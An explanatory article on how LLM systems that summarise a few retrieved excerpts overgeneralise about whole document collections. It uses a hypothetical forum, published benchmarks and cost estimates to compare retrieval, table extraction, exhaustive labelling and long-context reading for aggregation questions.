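# Overgeneralisation in LLM summaries of retrieved excerpts

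## What goes wrong when excerpts stand for a whole collection

People use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that read and write text, to answer questions about collections of documents too big to read in an afternoon, such as a support archive, a news site or several hundred interview transcripts. In many of these systems, a search step picks a few passages, or excerpts, and the model writes its answer from those without reading the whole collection. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It works well for looking up a fact but less well for describing the collection as a whole, because the model has only a few excerpts to work from. The model can then overgeneralise, which means making a claim that covers more people, documents, times or places than the evidence supports.

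Someone asks an LLM system whether users of a hypothetical forum with 10,000 threads are hostile to newcomers. The system retrieves 20 excerpts, each from a different thread, and 16 of them show hostility. It then writes, "Users of this forum are hostile to newcomers." That may be true, but 20 excerpts cannot establish whether it is, and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell that it is based on 20 threads.

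### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into excerpts. OpenAI's search service cuts files by default into pieces of 800 tokens, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, according to the company's *Retrieval* guide. A token is a short unit of text, often a word or part of one. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system to resemble those in industrial use and cut the documents in their main test into much smaller pieces of 128 tokens. An excerpt that short loses whatever the surrounding text made clear. When they asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, it missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred to the Philippines only as "the country". Similarly, a forum reply that reads "they did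 the same to me" doesn't show who "they" are or what they did.

Next, the system scores the excerpts. It turns each excerpt and the question into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then compares each excerpt's list with the question's, usually by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Arrows pointing the same way score 1. In an example from OpenAI, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no keywords with the question, and a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%. The score measures how close an excerpt is to the question, not how common its content is in the collection, so a question about hostility tends to bring hostile threads to the top.

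The system keeps only the k best-scoring excerpts, a practice called top-k retrieval. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that a RAG system in theory ranks and uses all documents, but in practice returns the top k. OpenAI's search service returns up to 10 results by default and 50 at most. In their main test, Leung and colleagues took the top eight, had a second model re-rank them, and kept five. The excerpts that remain after any re-ranking are called the retrieved set.

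Dropping a relevant excerpt can reverse an answer. In one of their cases, the system was asked which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. It answered Torres, with four years, and added that the context did not mention Price's sentence. Price had received eight years. The search had found the right excerpt, but the second ranking had removed it.

The number of excerpts retrieved, k, does not have to grow with the collection. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* documents an earlier tool, which the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026. With most models, the tool gave the model up to 20 excerpts by default. That default was the same for document stores that could hold 10,000 files and for those created from November 2025 onwards, which could hold 100 million. OpenAI listed summarisation among the tool's known limitations, because the tool was "optimized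 for search queries".

In the last step, software pastes the retrieved set and the question into a prompt, and the model writes the answer.

### What the prompt leaves out

OpenAI's sample code for this last step gives the model an instruction to answer concisely from the sources, then the excerpts with their file names, then the question. The search service also returns a similarity score for each excerpt and a field showing whether more results exist, but the sample code leaves both out of the prompt. The prompt also omits the number of files in the store. Leung and colleagues described the material to their model only as "extracted parts of some documents". They also told it to be concise and to answer "I don't know!" when it did not know.

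Either prompt would look the same whether the model had been given 20 threads out of 20 or 20 out of 10,000, so the model cannot match the breadth of its claims to the size of the collection. Developers know how many documents they loaded and can supply that number, but the samples don't include it.

The person reading the answer may see even less of the collection than the model did. In OpenAI's sample output from its current file search tool, the answer cites a file but the search results field is empty, so the reader doesn't see the excerpts the model worked from.

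Newer systems let the model run its own searches, often several, and open files that look relevant. This helps with the fixed limit of k, since a long search can go well beyond 20 excerpts, but it does not remove the difficulty. *Follow the Entities* (2026) describes an agent (an LLM that uses tools over several steps) that can search and read every file in a collection with ordinary commands. Its final selection may still omit documents that its searches do not return.

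### Two leaps

The sentence about the forum goes beyond its evidence twice. It generalises from the retrieved set (20 excerpts) to the collection (10,000 threads), and from the collection to a population, meaning the people or things outside the text. Here the population is the forum's users, including those who read but never post. Either generalisation can be wrong even if the other is right. Someone could read all 10,000 threads, find hostility in most of them, and still be wrong about the users, because a few busy members might have written nearly all the hostile replies.

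A system that passes a fixed number of excerpts to a model cannot draw on the rest of the collection when it answers. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Local to Global* that conventional RAG suits questions that a small set of records can answer but fails on questions such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*. One document can show when Einstein was born, but to find which profession in a collection of résumés has the longest average experience, a system has to go through all of them, and top-k retrieval leaves most of them out. Both teams were presenting a replacement for the conventional design, so they had a reason to stress its faults, but this part of their case follows from the design and hardly depends on their experiments.

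Measurements from Reddit illustrate the second leap. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared people's beliefs about the site with published data on its accounts. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment, and those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, toxic or otherwise. Across three studies, participants estimated on average that about 41% of accounts had posted such a comment. But in the first study, their estimate of how much of the site's content these accounts produced was 38%, close to the actual share. They seem to have had a fair sense of the volume but attributed it to far too many people.

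The size of the gap depends on the definition. The 3.1% figure counts only comments that a classifier expected nine in ten people to find toxic. At five in ten, 33.1% of accounts qualify, which is much closer to the guess of 41%. The guesses also came from people, and no LLM was involved. The distinction between a share of posts and a share of people still applies to summaries, since an accurate count of hostile threads would not show what share of the forum's users are hostile.

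### Why correct quotations do not prevent it

An LLM can overgeneralise without hallucinating, or making something up. All 16 hostile excerpts from the forum are real, and the model can quote each one word for word and link it to the right thread. Every quotation in the answer can have perfect citation support, meaning that the cited passage backs the sentence attached to it, and the general sentence "users are hostile" can still be false. That sentence is also vague, since it has no quantity word and could mean some users, most or all.

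Engineers who sort RAG errors by cause can easily miss overgeneralisation. Leung and colleagues distinguish 16 types of error and assign each to the stage that produced it: three to cutting up the documents, three to the search, two to the second ranking and eight to writing the answer. None of the 16 is overgeneralisation, though they do not present the list as exhaustive. Their test questions may explain the gap, since hardly any are about what a whole collection is like. Apart from the one about typhoons, the examples they print are about particular companies, court judgments or patients, and every example has a reference answer to check against.

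Their counts still help show how common fabrication was. Of the 832 wrong answers in the English part of their main dataset, which covers finance, law and medicine, 34 were classed as fabrication. In 229 the search had missed the relevant excerpts, in 207 splitting the documents had separated a passage from the context it needed, and in 178 the model had misread the excerpts it was given. The counts are rough, because an LLM assigned the error types and matched the human annotators' choice only 40.3% of the time. The answers also came from Llama 3 8B, which is small and old by now. If the counts are anywhere near right, though, a reader who looked only for made-up facts would have missed most of the errors.

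Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 when the team cut the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more excerpts to the model. The same changes would help less with the forum, because more excerpts would still cover only a small part of the threads and favour those closest to the question.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists "Inaccurate scope or generalization" as a category of error. The two organisations drew up the toolkit after 22 public broadcasters had checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT, for instance, put the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" at seven, when seven was the figure for the UK alone. The answers date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how often today's assistants make this error, but they illustrate it well.

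### The forms it takes

Some of the examples below are from the broadcasters' toolkit, one is from the study of RAG errors, and the two about the forum are invented.

- False prevalence gets a share wrong, often by dividing by the wrong total. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, but its source had enough data on only 29 of the 219.
- False typicality turns an unusual case into the normal one. After finding a single thread in which members drove a beginner away, the model writes that a first post on the forum typically ends like that.
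- False unanimity removes disagreement. Copilot used a Czech Radio article about a debate between two opposing views and reported one of them.
- False absence treats silence in the excerpts as proof that something did not happen or does not exist. Asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018, the system that Leung and colleagues built answered that the company had raised nothing, because its excerpts covered 2018 and did not mention fundraising.
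- False trend mistakes a difference between excerpts for a change over time. The model writes that the forum has grown more hostile, when the search happened to return friendly threads from early years and angry ones from recent years.
- A view pinned on a site or group makes the whole answerable for what one voice in it said. Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own.

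The error can understate a finding as well as exaggerate it. In the weather example, the correct figure was 25 out of 29, so the wrong total made the effect of climate change look far smaller than the source reported.

False absence can come from either leap. In the Green Fields case, neither the excerpts nor the full collection recorded whether the company had raised money, so the first leap, from excerpts to collection, happened to be correct. The second leap, from the collection to the world, was unjustified because a company can raise money without these documents recording it. The model should have responded that the documents did not contain the answer, and it had been explicitly instructed to admit when it did not know. In the case of the two defendants, the first leap failed because the collection did contain Price's eight-year sentence, but the model never received it.

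Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity reported finding no information on the subject in the material from 1tv.ge, the site of Georgia's public broadcaster. From this it concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not made the salute. The broadcaster's evaluator objected that a site with no information on an event can neither confirm nor deny it. The answer combines a false absence with a view wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* allows its categories to overlap in this way within a single answer.

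LLM summaries attribute one person's view to a whole source often enough that it happens by accident with ordinary news, where an outlet publishes many people's opinions under its own name. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but ZDF was reporting a claim by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Attributing a view to a forum needs even more care, because a forum has thousands of members and no editorial line.

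## Matching the way of reading to the question

Whether 20 excerpts are enough depends on the question. On the hypothetical forum with 10,000 threads, they can show that a hostile thread exists, but not what share of the threads are hostile. The question about share is an aggregation question, because answering it requires combining evidence from many or all of the documents. Top-k retrieval doesn't suit aggregation questions, which also include "how many", "what is typical" and "which is the oldest".

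### Sorting the question

A useful test is whether an unread document could change the answer. One thread out of 10,000 can settle whether forum members have ever driven a beginner away, but any unread thread could change the figure for how often this happens.

The asker first has to decide what to count. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of ambiguity that can change a count. In one of its examples, the number of experiments that mention a certain dataset is 52 if each paper counts as an experiment and 136 if each section does. On the forum, the asker has to decide what makes a thread hostile, which years to include, and whether to count threads, replies or members. Once that is settled, most questions about a collection fall into one of six types.

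Questions about whether something exists are the easiest when the answer is yes. If the search finds nothing, any claim that the thing doesn't exist depends on every document the search left out.

A question about what one document says also needs only a few excerpts, but they have to come from the right document. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) asked a conventional RAG system what supply-chain risks the drug company Moderna had disclosed. The collection held 508,714 excerpts from company reports. The system retrieved eight excerpts about supply-chain risk, but they came from other companies' reports, including NVIDIA's. The same question had worked when the collection covered a single month of filings. Amin expects a filter on the company's identifier would very likely fix this.

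Better navigation also helps. *RIT-RAG* (Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) searches for promising places, then shows the model the headings around them so that it can choose which sections to read. On 2.84 million pages of product documentation, this beat the strongest alternative by 6.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The method makes passages easier to find, but it doesn't count anything.

To say how common a feature is, a system needs to know how many documents have it and how many documents there are. Identifying a typical document is just as hard, because that requires knowing what most of the others are like.

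Absence is the most demanding type, since one overlooked document can refute the claim. Even a complete reading covers only what the documents record.

Questions about how groups differ need a share for each group. Suppose a forum has 9,000 threads on its technical board and 1,000 on its beginners' board, and a search retrieves 12 hostile threads from the technical board and four from the beginners' board. The search has found three times as many hostile threads on the technical board, but three times as many per thousand on the beginners' board. Neither figure includes the hostile threads that the search missed. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) presents a benchmark close to this case, with 6,027 aggregation questions about 182,330 real conversations with chatbots. These can include questions about which concerns are emerging in a particular demographic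 group. Existing methods either reasoned poorly or cost too much to run.

An aggregation question can become a lookup if someone has already done the counting. If the forum's moderators publish a yearly tally of hostile threads, one excerpt from it is enough to answer the question, and the summary should credit the figure to the moderators.

Software can do a rough version of this sorting. *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (2026) uses a benchmark that labels each question as fact lookup, reasoning across documents, or summarisation of the collection. About 30% of the questions are labelled as summarisation. The benchmark's creators compared five designs and found that none was best for every question. Three labels are too few for the forum, though, because a count, a typical case and a comparison of groups each need a different kind of reading.

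### How retrieval performs on aggregation questions

Luo and colleagues built GlobalQA, a benchmark with more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 real résumés. The questions ask a system to count, to sort, to find the highest or lowest value, or to list the top few. For each question, software chose a chain of searches and set operations, ran it to get an answer, and then wrote the question. An LLM also went through the whole collection to catch résumés that the searches had missed. An answer can depend on up to 50 résumés, and 42.6% of the questions depend on more than 20.

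The benchmark scores answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the given answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the system gave), on a scale of 0 to 100. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the best existing method was plain RAG, which passed 20 documents to the model and scored 1.51. The 20-document limit explains only part of the failure, because more than half of the questions depend on 20 résumés or fewer, and the system must have failed nearly all of those too.

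Similar methods do much better when a question needs only two or three documents. IRCoT, which alternates between searching and reasoning, scored 41.10 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, but only 1.02 on GlobalQA with the same model.

The team's system, GlobalRAG, scored 6.63. It fetches whole résumés instead of excerpts, uses a small LLM to discard the irrelevant ones, and counts and sorts with ordinary code. Fetching whole documents mattered most. In a separate test, switching back to 512-token excerpts cut F1 from 7.27 to 0.40. GlobalRAG's largest gain was in sorting, but on counting questions it scored 0.01 with the 14-billion-parameter model, worse than plain RAG's 0.93.

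Newer results are better, but counting is still weak. In *Learning to Program Retrievals*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short search programs that can run several searches, merge the results and pass on only what the model needs. In October 2026 their best system scored 19.11 on GlobalQA, against 4.35 for plain RAG with the same model, but it scored only 6.05 on counting. These scores are based on comparing lists of document identifiers, so they can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading models might do considerably better.

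### A plausible count from almost no evidence

GlobalQA mainly shows that the answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AggBench, also measures how much of the evidence a system found. Each of its 362 questions requires finding everything that meets a condition, as in "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" An LLM checked each question against each excerpt, and people then verified the cases it had not ruled out.

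The core version covers 45 research papers, cut into 4,755 excerpts. The full version adds unrelated documents to reach 16,294 excerpts and drops some of the questions. Only 1.09% of its excerpts contain relevant evidence.

On the full version, plain RAG with the model GPT-4o-mini had an evidence recall of 0.008, meaning that it found less than 1% of the relevant excerpts. The team's method, DFA (short for disambiguation, filtering and aggregation), reached 0.211 with the same model and 0.490 with Gemini-3-Flash. DFA works in three steps:

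1. It looks for ambiguities in the question, asks the user about them and rewrites the question.
2. It narrows the collection with exact and approximate text matching. It keeps the excerpts it has set aside, so it can go back if a filter turns out to be too strict.
3. An LLM checks the remaining excerpts in batches and merges duplicates, so that two mentions of one dataset count once.

One question was how many papers apply to the legal domain. Plain RAG ranked a relevant excerpt too low and missed it. DFA filtered for words such as "legal" and "law", adjusted the filter and got the count right.

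Overall, though, plain RAG gave more accurate counts than DFA on the full version with the same model. Its counts were off by 2.3 on average, compared with 3.2 for DFA. As a fraction of the true number, the average error was 0.533 for plain RAG and 0.861 for DFA.

This is probably because the true numbers are small. Of the 362 questions, 197 have an answer of five or less, so a system that has read almost nothing and guesses three will often be close. Relative error also penalises high guesses more than low ones, because an undercount can't give an error above 1. If the true number is four, answering zero gives an error of 1, while answering 12 gives an error of 2. DFA collects more candidates, so it has more chances to count something that doesn't belong.

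The team also had GPT-4o-mini answer without any documents. On the core version, its median error was half the true number, the same as plain RAG's, but its average error was more than twice plain RAG's. A plausible number therefore doesn't show that a system has read the evidence. To check, a reader needs the list of items counted.

Finding more evidence doesn't guarantee a better count. DFA found almost as much of the evidence with the model Qwen3-32B as with Gemini-3-Flash (0.482 against 0.490), but its relative error was more than twice as large with Qwen3-32B. DFA's coverage did help on the core version, where its recall was 0.623 and its counts were off by 2.7 on average, against 3.5 for plain RAG.

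### Why raising k did not repair the counts

The obvious remedy is to retrieve more excerpts. If each of 20 excerpts comes from a different thread, the model can count at most 20 hostile threads, whether the forum has 30 of them or 3,000. A larger k lifts that ceiling. Zhu and colleagues tried it with plain RAG on the core version of AggBench:

| Excerpts passed on (k) | Evidence recall | Mean relative error | Median relative error |
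|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.598 | 0.429 |
| 20 | 0.093 | 1.039 | 0.444 |
| 50 | 0.072 | 1.855 | 0.500 |

The median error hardly changed, so the typical answer got no better, but the mean error quadrupled. Since an undercount can't produce an error above 1, the model must have overcounted badly on some questions, probably because most of the extra excerpts were irrelevant and it counted some of them anyway. Recall fell at the end, even though the top 50 excerpts should include the top 20, so small differences in recall deserve little weight here.

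On a second benchmark, which the team made by rewriting database tables as text, increasing the number of excerpts from five to 20 nearly tripled recall, from 0.181 to 0.521. The relative error barely changed, going from 0.666 to 0.657. On the résumés, Luo and colleagues found that IRCoT did best with 10 documents and worse with 30 than with five. GlobalRAG, which discards irrelevant documents before it counts, kept improving up to 30.

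A larger k helps with lookups because one more excerpt may contain the answer. For a count, the system also has to reject the irrelevant material that comes with the extra evidence and determine when it has found everything that should be counted.

### Summarising everything and merging the summaries

A model can also read the whole collection in pieces. It summarises each document or batch with the question in mind, then merges the summaries, in several rounds if they don't fit into one prompt. This leaves no document out, but each merge loses information. If three of 50 batch summaries mention hostility, the model may drop the count and write that some users report hostility.

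*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a model that splits its reading among several agents and then merges their results. When the task was to find the most common words in a long text, the merge lost information, and the model's performance fell as the text grew longer and filler diluted those words.

For counts, it is safer to have the model label each thread as hostile, not hostile or unclear, for example, and have ordinary code add up the labels. The summary can then give the number of threads with each label and the total number of threads. Some labels will be wrong, but a person can check them one by one.

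GraphRAG, the system that Edge and colleagues published in 2024 for questions about a whole collection, merges summaries by topic. It works roughly as follows, going by the accounts in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) and *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026):

1. An LLM goes through the excerpts and extracts people, places and other things, along with the links between them. Together these form a graph.
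2. An algorithm splits the graph into groups of closely linked items.
3. An LLM summarises each group, starting with the smallest. For a larger group, it works from the smaller groups' summaries if the details don't fit into the prompt.
4. When a question comes in, the system shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches. An LLM answers from each batch and rates how helpful the result is.
5. The system passes on the most helpful results until the prompt is full, and an LLM writes the final answer.

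This approach suits a question such as "What are the main themes?", because the summaries draw on the whole collection. It works poorly for questions about how common something is, because a group of linked items doesn't correspond to a number of documents. The last step also drops the lowest-rated material, much as top-k retrieval does.

In the original tests on two datasets, GraphRAG beat conventional RAG at every level of summary, with an LLM judging which of two answers was better. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) later found the test questions too broad and vague, because the LLM that wrote them had seen only rough summaries of the texts. *TRIAGE* (2026) objects that such judgements vary from run to run and with the order of the answers. The judge also often belongs to the same model family as the system it is judging, and nobody checks whether the retrieved material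 contained the necessary facts.

*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphRAG on aggregation questions about hotels, and it scored 1.45 out of 100 on 50 pages and 1.04 on 350. GraphRAG's designers built it for broad themes, so these scores mostly show how it performs when used to count.

### Extracting a table and querying it

If the documents all describe the same kind of thing, a system can turn them into a table before anyone asks a question. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. An LLM proposes columns based on 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions. For hotel pages, these might be name, city and guest rating. An LLM then reads every document and fills in one row for each. When a question arrives, an LLM translates it into SQL, a standard language for querying databases,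 and the database computes the answer from all the rows.

The team tested this on 350 invented hotel pages with 193 questions. Structured RAG got 51.8% right with columns it proposed itself and 89.9% with columns written by hand. Conventional RAG got 33.1%, and an OpenAI service that could search several times got 18.4%. The team suggests that the service's model didn't stop searching at the right point.

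Another test used Wikipedia pages on 22 football World Cups. One question asked for the average number of goals per tournament, which is 123.64. Conventional RAG retrieved figures for only 13 tournaments, divided their 1,739 goals by 13 and answered 133.8. The division was correct, and the answer would look convincing to anyone who didn't know how many tournaments there should be. The hotels are the better test because the model o3 answered 71.2% of the World Cup questions correctly without seeing any documents.

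The table loses whatever the columns leave out or define badly. On aggregation questions about company accounts, Structured RAG answered 23.4% correctly with columns it generated itself, against 59.8% for conventional RAG. One column description, for capital expenditure, gave no unit, so the table recorded both a million and a billion as 1. Hand-written columns, which took a few hours to prepare, raised the result to 72.5%.

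Tables work best when the documents already contain structured fields. Amin compared three designs on regulatory filings from 10,511 companies, with five aggregation questions asked three times each. A system that wrote SQL queries passed all 15 attempts, and one that used a graph of filing metadata passed six. The graph system correctly named Delaware as the most common place of incorporation for subsidiaries, but it gave one company's count, 2,415, instead of the total, 62,504. Conventional RAG, with eight excerpts, passed none, but it reported that it couldn't answer, which is much better than a confident generalisation. The whole test had only 20 questions and one collection, so the exact scores may not carry over.

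A table also has trouble with questions that nobody foresaw. For example, a table of the forum's posts might have columns for date, board and number of replies, but none for hostility. *Structure then Query* (2026) describes a system that extracts missing fields when a question needs them. It first narrows the collection using the existing columns, then runs an LLM or another extractor on the remaining documents. It also caps the number of LLM calls for each question, so anyone using a count from such a system should check whether the system reached the cap.

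### Exact operations over the collection

ScalableRAG, which Hasson and colleagues built, doesn't need a table prepared in advance. It starts with a set of all the documents. An agent uses a text pattern to split the set into documents that match and documents that don't, and the system stores each group under a name. The agent can then combine, intersect or subtract sets, pull a number or date out of each document, and have code count or average the results. On the forum, it could select the threads from 2025, narrow them to those containing "locked by a moderator", and count them.

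After each split, the system reports how many rejected documents contain the question's main keyword and shows some examples, so the agent can notice if its pattern was too narrow.

The result is exact only in that the system applies the pattern to the whole set and counts every match. The agent still has to choose a pattern that captures what the question means, which is easy for a fixed phrase such as a lock notice but very hard for hostility. An exact count of matches to a pattern made of insults would include friendly teasing and miss polite cruelty. The system can also run an embedding search, but Hasson and colleagues warn that the number of results it lists is no substitute for an exhaustive count.

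On 50 hotel pages, ScalableRAG scored 71.74 out of 100, against 35.51 for Structured RAG with automatically proposed columns. Without its stored sets, ScalableRAG scored 38.4, which suggests that the sets account for most of its advantage. On 350 pages, a version of ScalableRAG with a light index scored 62.44, against 46.63 for Structured RAG. The comparison left out hand-written columns. Structured RAG's own team had reported 89.9% with them, though under a different LLM judge. For a fixed collection with predictable questions, spending a few hours on good columns may still be a better use of time.

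ScalableRAG also scored 81.5 in a test on up to 5 million documents. But the test used lookup questions, so the result is weak evidence about how well it answers counting questions at that scale.

### Putting the whole collection into the prompt

A small collection can fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. *Trained Agentic Context Management* gives GPT-5.4's limit as a million tokens, which would hold about 1,250 threads of 800 tokens. Loading the whole collection removes the search step and its omissions, although a model may not use everything in its window.

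It is worth checking that the whole collection fits in the model's context window. When Koshorek and colleagues tried to give o3 all the World Cup pages, only eight of the 22 tournaments fit, and the model calculated its average from only those eight.

Even when all the text fits in the context window, counting gets harder as the text grows. In one part of *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of aggregation questions over long texts, the model has to classify many short items and then answer a question about all of them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 90.94 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 62.42 on texts of 128,000. GPT-5's score fell from 85.56 to 46.36. A text of 128,000 tokens holds only 160 forum threads.

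Those models are about a year old, but the problem persisted in October 2026, when *Trained Agentic Context Management* described the Oolong benchmark as not yet saturated by frontier models. In the paper's own small test, a much smaller model that split the reading among agents matched GPT-5.4 on texts longer than 40,000 tokens.

Splitting the reading also works for much longer texts. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided the text among subagents and scored above 86% on Oolong at lengths up to 524,000 tokens, and above 76% at up to 4 million. Four million tokens is about 5,000 threads, or half the forum. It scored lower on questions with a numeric answer, at 69.33%, partly because an answer that is off by one loses a quarter of the mark.

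### What it costs to read everything

Suppose the forum's 10,000 threads average 800 tokens each. Reading them all takes 8 million tokens, while 20 excerpts of that length take 16,000. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), a million new input tokens cost $5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol as of 29 September 2026.

| | 20 excerpts | All 10,000 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 16,000 | 8 million |
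| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.08 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.064 | $32 |

Reading everything costs 500 times as much, but the total is still modest for an important question. The bill would be somewhat higher than that total. If the model reads each thread separately, with 200 tokens of instructions each time, the instructions add 2 million tokens, or $10 at the full Opus price. The model's output also costs extra.

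The cost grows quickly if many people ask questions and each question triggers a new reading. *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (2026) calls running an LLM over every document prohibitively expensive for databases whose users expect a quick answer. The usual way to reduce the cost is to score all the documents with a cheaper method, accept or reject the clear cases, and send only the doubtful ones to the LLM. The saving depends on the cheaper method being right about the cases it treats as clear.

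It also helps to record several features of each forum thread in a single pass, such as whether it is hostile, whether it involves a newcomer, which board it is on and how it ends. Later questions about those features then require almost no further reading. For a question about how common something is, reading a random sample of threads takes less work than reading them all.

### Choosing a way of reading

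The table applies all this to the forum.

| Type of question | Example | What the answer depends on | Suitable way of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does something exist? | Has anyone driven a beginner away? | One matching thread, if the answer is yes | Top-k retrieval. If it finds nothing, treat the question as one about absence. |
| What does one document say? | Why did the moderators lock this thread? | The right thread, with enough context | Filter by title or identifier, then read the thread. |
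| How common is it? | What share of threads are hostile? | The number of hostile threads and the total | Label every thread and let code count. A table or exact filter is enough for features such as dates or fixed phrases. |
| What is typical? | How does a newcomer's first thread usually end? | How all such threads end | Record the ending of each one and compare the frequencies. Merged summaries can suggest themes but not how common they are. |
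| What is absent? | Has nobody ever complained about the moderators? | Every thread | Run exact searches for likely wordings, then read everything that remains, because a complaint can take many forms. |
| How do groups differ? | Is the beginners' board more hostile than the technical board? | The share of hostile threads on each board | Label the threads on both boards by the same rule, record the board, and compare shares. |

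## Finding out how the excerpts were selected

Readers often get a summary built on top-k retrieval without having chosen that method themselves. What they can conclude about the whole collection depends on how the excerpts were selected. In a random sample of the forum, every thread has the same chance of selection, so the share of hostile threads in the sample tends to be close to the share on the forum. Top-k retrieval favours excerpts that resemble the question, so asking about helpfulness instead of hostility would bring up thank-you notes from the same forum.

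### How far a search can distort a share

Let p be the prevalence of a feature, the share of the collection that has it. Let r be how many times more likely the search is to retrieve an item with the feature than an item without it.

Suppose the collection has N items and the search retrieves a fraction q of those without the feature. It then retrieves a fraction rq of those with it. The retrieved set holds Nprq items with the feature and N(1 − p)q items without it. Dividing the number with the feature by the total cancels N and q:

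share in the retrieved set = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If r is 1, the share in the retrieved set equals p. Any other value of r means there is selection bias, because the feature someone wants to measure also affects which items they see.

Suppose that 600 of the forum's 10,000 threads are hostile, so p is 0.06. The search retrieves 16 of those 600, or 2.67%, and four of the other 9,400, or 0.043%. Dividing the two rates gives an r of about 63. Then pr is 3.76 and 1 − p is 0.94, so the hostile share of the retrieved threads is 3.76 / 4.70, or 80%, compared with 6% in the whole forum.

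A reader who sees 16 hostile excerpts out of 20 can't work backwards to p, because many combinations of p and r give the same result:

| Hostile share of the forum (p) | r that produces 16 hostile excerpts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 6% | 63 |
| 1% | 396 |

The missing number has to come from outside the 20 retrieved excerpts, for instance from a random sample, because reading the excerpts more carefully won't provide it.

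The value of r also changes with the question. If someone asks whether the forum is welcoming, r for hostile threads may fall below 1. At 0.5, hostile threads would make up about 3% of the results, and a set of 20 would probably contain one or none. A high r is useful when someone wants examples of hostility. It becomes a problem when the summary uses those examples to measure how common hostility is.

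Even a neutral question can have an r far from 1. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of short biographies with questions such as who had an impact as a philosopher. Men made up about 75% of the collection but 90% of the top results, which gives an r of about 3. Some of that gap may arise because the 55 occupations they asked about don't necessarily match the mix of occupations in the collection.

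Keyword searches distort shares too. In *HistoRAG*, a 2026 project on retrieval for historians, a keyword search of an archive found 4,207 articles. Readers' letters made up 3.9% of them but 11% of the archive, so r for letters was about a third. An embedding search for letters about hopes and fears returned 150 excerpts, which included only 21 of the 163 letters that the keyword search had found. A historian would have generalised from largely different letters depending on which search they used.

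### Filters on either side of the ranking

A reader can first ask which sources the system indexed and which it failed to load. Moderators may have deleted the forum's worst threads, and the software may have skipped private boards or text inside screenshots. Each of these gaps would make hostility look rarer than it is. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that preparing the documents, before any search ran, changed which test questions the system could answer.

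Near-duplicates can take several of the 20 places. Forum members quote each other, so one insult may appear in five replies. Excerpts can also overlap. With the OpenAI defaults described earlier, each excerpt shares half its text with the next, so most sentences appear twice in the index.

Prolific authors have a similar effect. Sixteen hostile excerpts from 16 threads could all come from three members. *WARP* (2026), a paper on retrieving opinions from reviews, warns that people with strong positive or negative experiences write more than their share of reviews and that some groups write none.

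Some excerpts turn up for many different questions because their embeddings are close to many others. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) calls this "hubness" and lists it as a source of systematic bias. A reader who asks five questions and sees the same excerpt each time may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

Some systems remove duplicates with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks excerpts that are relevant but unlike those already picked. This can also remove disagreement. Two members who argue for and against the same rule may use almost the same words, so MMR tends to drop one of their excerpts, as Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*.

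A system may rank excerpts by popularity or date if it uses a site's own search box or re-ranks its results. Sorting by number of replies favours arguments if arguments attract replies. Sorting by date can make a summary meant to cover ten years cover only the last month. The *HistoRAG* search took 50 excerpts from each decade, which ensures that every decade is represented but gives a decade with few letters as much weight as one with many.

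Cutting excerpts from their context can also change what they seem to show. An excerpt may contain an insult only because a moderator quoted it in a reprimand, or it may end just before an apology that followed. The type of document matters too, and Agrawal and colleagues note that a similarity search can't distinguish an official list of shipping rates from a seller's complaint about them.

### Searches that stop early

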